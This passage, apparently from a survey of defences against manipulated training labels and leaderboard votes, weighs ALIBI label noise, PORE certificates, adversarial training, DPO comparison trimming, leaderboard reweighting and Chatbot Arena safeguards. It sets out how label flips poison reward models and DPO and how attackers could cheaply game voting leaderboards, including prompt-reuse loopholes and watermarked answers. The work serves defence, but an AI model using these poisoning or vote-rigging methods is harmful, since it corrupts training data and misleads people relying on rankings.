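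Vote filtering has the same problem. If one model beats another in 75% of their battles, the strictest filter above deletes every new vote for the weaker model and keeps only its losses. As these losses accumulate, the gap between the two models' scores grows larger than people's preferences justify.

Early detectors of fake profiles misclassified many genuine users with extreme tastes, according to Sundar and colleagues. Researchers responded by adding statistics designed for particular attacks, but this ties the detector to known attack patterns. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, warn that such a detector may miss a new attack and still harm genuine users' recommendations.

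When attackers are rare, even a test with a low error rate can flag mostly honest voters. The voter test above wrongly flags about 1% of honest voters. On a platform with 100,000 honest voters and 100 attackers, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people. Even if it also caught every attacker, about 10 of every 11 flagged accounts would belong to honest voters.

An operator can reduce this harm by asking flagged users to verify their identity instead of deleting their labels. This works for voters and reviewers with active accounts, but not for a finished dataset whose annotators can no longer be reached.

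### Noise that masks individual labels

ALIBI, a method from privacy research, keeps every training example but adds random noise to the labels. The operator then uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of each possible original label given the noisy one, and trains on these probabilities. The noise provides differential privacy, so changing one label can multiply the probability of any training result by at most exp(ε). A smaller ε requires more noise.

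This guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker changes more labels, because changing k labels can multiply the probability of a result by up to exp(kε). With ε = 0.1, changing one label can raise the probability by at most 11%, but changing 90 could multiply it by up to about 8,100. Experiments therefore have to show whether the method protects against an attack that flips dozens of labels.

Wu and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the data:

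| Data | Effect of ALIBI |
|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 10% of labels flipped | Promotion success fell from 100% to about 60%, and demotion success to about 40% |
| Simulated robots | Much less successful attacks on Hopper and Walker, but not on Reacher |
| Atari games | Some protection, about as much as the high-loss filter |
| Chatbot answers, 0.3% of labels flipped | None |

ALIBI was the most effective defence overall, but attacks on the robots and games still worked fairly well when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels.

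ALIBI may have failed on the chatbot data because that data is repetitive. Independent noise tends to cancel out over many similar comparisons, while the attacker's flips all push in the same direction. If this explanation is right, ALIBI is weakest on datasets where a small attack does the most damage. The tests may also overstate its benefit, because they used attacks designed for undefended models. An attacker who knew about the noise could account for it when choosing flips.

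### Certificates for recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds whatever ratings the fake users give. The method draws many equal-sized random samples of users and trains a separate recommender on each. Each recommender votes for the items it would suggest to each user in its sample, and each user sees the ten items with the most votes. The attack can't affect a recommender trained on a sample with no fake users.

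With at most e fake users, at least r of the items a user would have seen without an attack are guaranteed to stay on the list. The operator calculates r for each user from the recommenders' votes. A user whose ten items won by wide margins gets a higher r than one whose items barely made the list. The operator can also apply the calculation to films the user is known to like, which gives a minimum for the quality of the recommendations.

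The size of the samples largely determines how many fake users the method can withstand. In the main tests on MovieLens-100K, each sample contained 200 of the 943 users. One fake user would appear in 21% of such samples, and if there were three, at least one would appear in 51%. The proof treats every recommender trained on a sample containing a fake user as if the attacker controlled it. The guaranteed r therefore falls as fake users are added, and it can reach zero when they make up a large share of all users. With smaller samples, the method would withstand more fake users, but each recommender would be less accurate.

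The method reduces accuracy little, if at all, when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues measured precision, the share of the ten recommended films that were among the ratings they held back for testing. The method changed an item-based recommender's precision from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens-100K and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens-1M. It raised BPR's precision from 32.4% to 36.3% on MovieLens-1M.

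The amount of computation is a bigger drawback. The main experiments trained 100,000 recommenders per dataset. Far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but the guarantee becomes weaker because the vote shares are less certain. The experiment on MovieLens-10M used only 1,000. The operator also has to calculate the guarantee from ratings known to be clean, so it covers fake users who arrive later but not ones already in the data.

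Jia and colleagues designed the guarantee for attacks that make recommendations worse overall and left promotion of a chosen item to future work. An attacker promoting an item needs only one of the ten places, so a guarantee that nine of the original items will stay does not rule out a successful promotion.

This gap would be hard to close. In the main tests each recommender voted for a single item, so the tenth-placed item had at most 10% of a user's votes. In the worst case, one fake user on MovieLens-100K could direct 21% of the votes to the target, enough for a place on the list. In practice, a fake user has far less control over a recommender trained on 200 people, but the proof has to cover that possibility. A useful guarantee against promotion would need much smaller samples or a limit on one user's influence on a recommender.

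Adversarial training provides no such guarantee but has done well in tests against actual attacks. In each round, the software finds the small change Δ to the users' and items' factors Θ that would damage the recommendations most. It then minimises

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ),

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. The recommender thus learns factors that still work after a moderate disturbance, such as one from false ratings. Attackers can use the same idea in reverse, as in the sharpness-aware attack described earlier.

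Zhang and colleagues improved the method by allowing larger changes for users with larger factors. On average, attacks succeeded 45% less often than against the best competing defence, and recommendations were 14% better than those of the undefended recommender (both relative changes). Their proof covers a simplified recommender with a single item, so the evidence for real catalogues comes from the experiments.

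### Removing influential comparisons before DPO

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a defence for DPO that limits the influence of comparisons without trying to identify the false ones. It ranks comparisons by the length of the fixed vector by which a flip shifts the gradient in a log-linear policy:

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖,

where ψ gives the features of the two answers to prompt x. The length is the same whichever answer won, so an attacker who only flips labels can't disguise it.

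The operator chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flips. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest s before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight, and those with the largest s get the least.

Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever K labels the attacker flips, the gradient after trimming differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(K · δ + S) / N + K · δ / (N − K).

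Here N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K largest lengths, and δ is the next largest length. The first term accounts for the information lost by trimming honest comparisons, and the second accounts for flips among the comparisons that remain.

This bound does not show that trimming helps, because without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is never more than the bound with trimming. The paper also has a tighter bound, which replaces the first term with the actual effect of trimming on clean data. That version could show a benefit, but an operator can't calculate it without the clean labels.

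The experiments are more informative. They used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped, and trained only the weights on fixed text features. The table shows how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies.

| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
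| Flips the comparisons with the largest s | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did very well against the first attack because it removed exactly the comparisons the attacker had flipped. The second attack is more realistic, since the attacker chose flips for their combined effect on the policy. Trimming reduced the distance by only 9% against this attack, and soft trimming by 5%. All three policies in that row also had a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

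In tests on three datasets, combining trimming with this penalty worked better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This is a serious limitation, because flipping 0.3% to 10% of the labels was enough to promote a target in many of the reward-model experiments. The operator also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the operator discards more honest comparisons than necessary.

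### Changing how a leaderboard counts votes

Fleisig and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would resist strategic nomination, in which someone enters extra models. They started from a variant of the Borda count that gives a candidate 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on. Differences near the bottom of a voter's list hardly matter under this rule, so adding weak candidates achieves less. Nauru uses it, and tactical voting and nomination seem far less effective there than under the ordinary Borda count in Kiribati.

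To adapt the rule to pairwise votes, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by how many others they beat head to head. A win by the model in place r then gets the weight

w = (1 − b) + b/r,

where b runs from 0 (the ordinary method) to 1. The best compromise in their tests was b = 0.75. With that setting, a win counts 1 for the top model, 0.33 for the tenth and 0.27 for the fiftieth.

The rule cut the largest possible rise from nomination from 15 places to 8. The average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the rule prevents extreme rises but not ordinary ones. Fleisig and colleagues have not yet tested it against false votes.

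The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. If the fiftieth-ranked model wins 30% of its battles against the top-ranked model, its wins make up only about 10% of the total after weighting, as if it were much weaker. This can make it harder for models that start low to rise, even if they deserve a higher rank.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group the same weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking, but it could make small groups attractive targets. Their dataset has about 100,000 votes in around 40 languages. With equal weights, a vote in a language with only 20 votes would count as much as 125 average votes. Capping the weight of large groups instead would avoid this problem because it would not inflate the weight of small ones.

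### More annotators and repeated labels

Developers who hire their annotators can make manipulation harder before training starts. Wu and colleagues recommend having many annotators each label a small share of the data, collecting several labels per comparison, and using the majority label.

Majority voting works well when honest annotators agree. In the earlier case, four malicious annotators out of 70 control 5.7% of a dataset with one label per comparison. If the operator instead assigns each comparison to three randomly chosen annotators, malicious annotators have a majority in only 0.7% of cases. With five annotators per comparison, they have a majority in 0.07%.

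Taking the majority of three labels works much less well on questions that divide people, because a single malicious annotator decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If two honest annotators split 39% of the time, as the agreement rate in BeaverTails suggests, the four malicious annotators would decide about 7% of all comparisons, slightly more than if each comparison had only one label. They could no longer reverse clear-cut comparisons, but they would keep their influence over close ones.

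An operator can reduce this influence by keeping the vote shares instead of only the winner. A two-to-one result then enters training as a two-thirds preference, and one false vote changes it by a third instead of reversing it. The operator can also leave out comparisons where the annotators are divided, but this again removes evidence of honest disagreement.

### Chatbot Arena's safeguards and their cost to attackers

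Public leaderboards can't choose their voters, so their operators try to make false votes expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the cost of an attack with N actions at

⌈N/m⌉ · c(account) + N · c(action) + c(detector),

where m is the number of actions that the platform allows per account. An action is a vote or any other interaction with the site. The last term is the cost of building software that recognises the target's answers.

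Without safeguards, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action. The researchers estimate the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for the detector. Chatbot Arena always had more protection than this. Before working with the researchers, it used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users, and discarded votes where an answer contained a model's name. In January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from software.

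Logins make accounts more expensive for an attacker, particularly if they require a phone number, and rate limits increase the number of accounts needed. With a limit of 100 interactions per account, the simulated climb from fifth place to first, which took 206,000 interactions, would need 2,060 accounts. At $3 each, roughly the price implied by the estimate for Community Notes, these accounts would cost about $6,200. A CAPTCHA adds the fee that a solving service charges per test.

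Requiring logins could also change who votes and how, because some people behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. The researchers suggest basing rate limits on normal use, such as the number of queries the median user makes. A limit at the median would slow attackers considerably but also restrict half of the honest users.

Rejecting repeated prompts could raise the cost much more. The attacker would have to write a new prompt and train a new detector for every action, which would cost about $2.20 each time, or about $450,000 for 206,000 interactions. But if the platform checks only prompts that lead to a vote, an attacker could reuse one prompt until the target answers it, and would need a new one only after voting. The same attack requires 3,127 votes, so it would then cost about $6,900.

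Fleisig and colleagues recommend that platforms stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting, which would close this loophole. This restriction could also push attackers towards voting on the target's rivals, which moved models further in the simulations. Unique prompts also do little to stop a developer that has hidden a watermark in its own model's answers, because the watermark identifies those answers whatever the prompt.

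The researchers conclude that these measures make an attack much more expensive but can't rule one out, since a wealthy attacker could hire many real people to vote.
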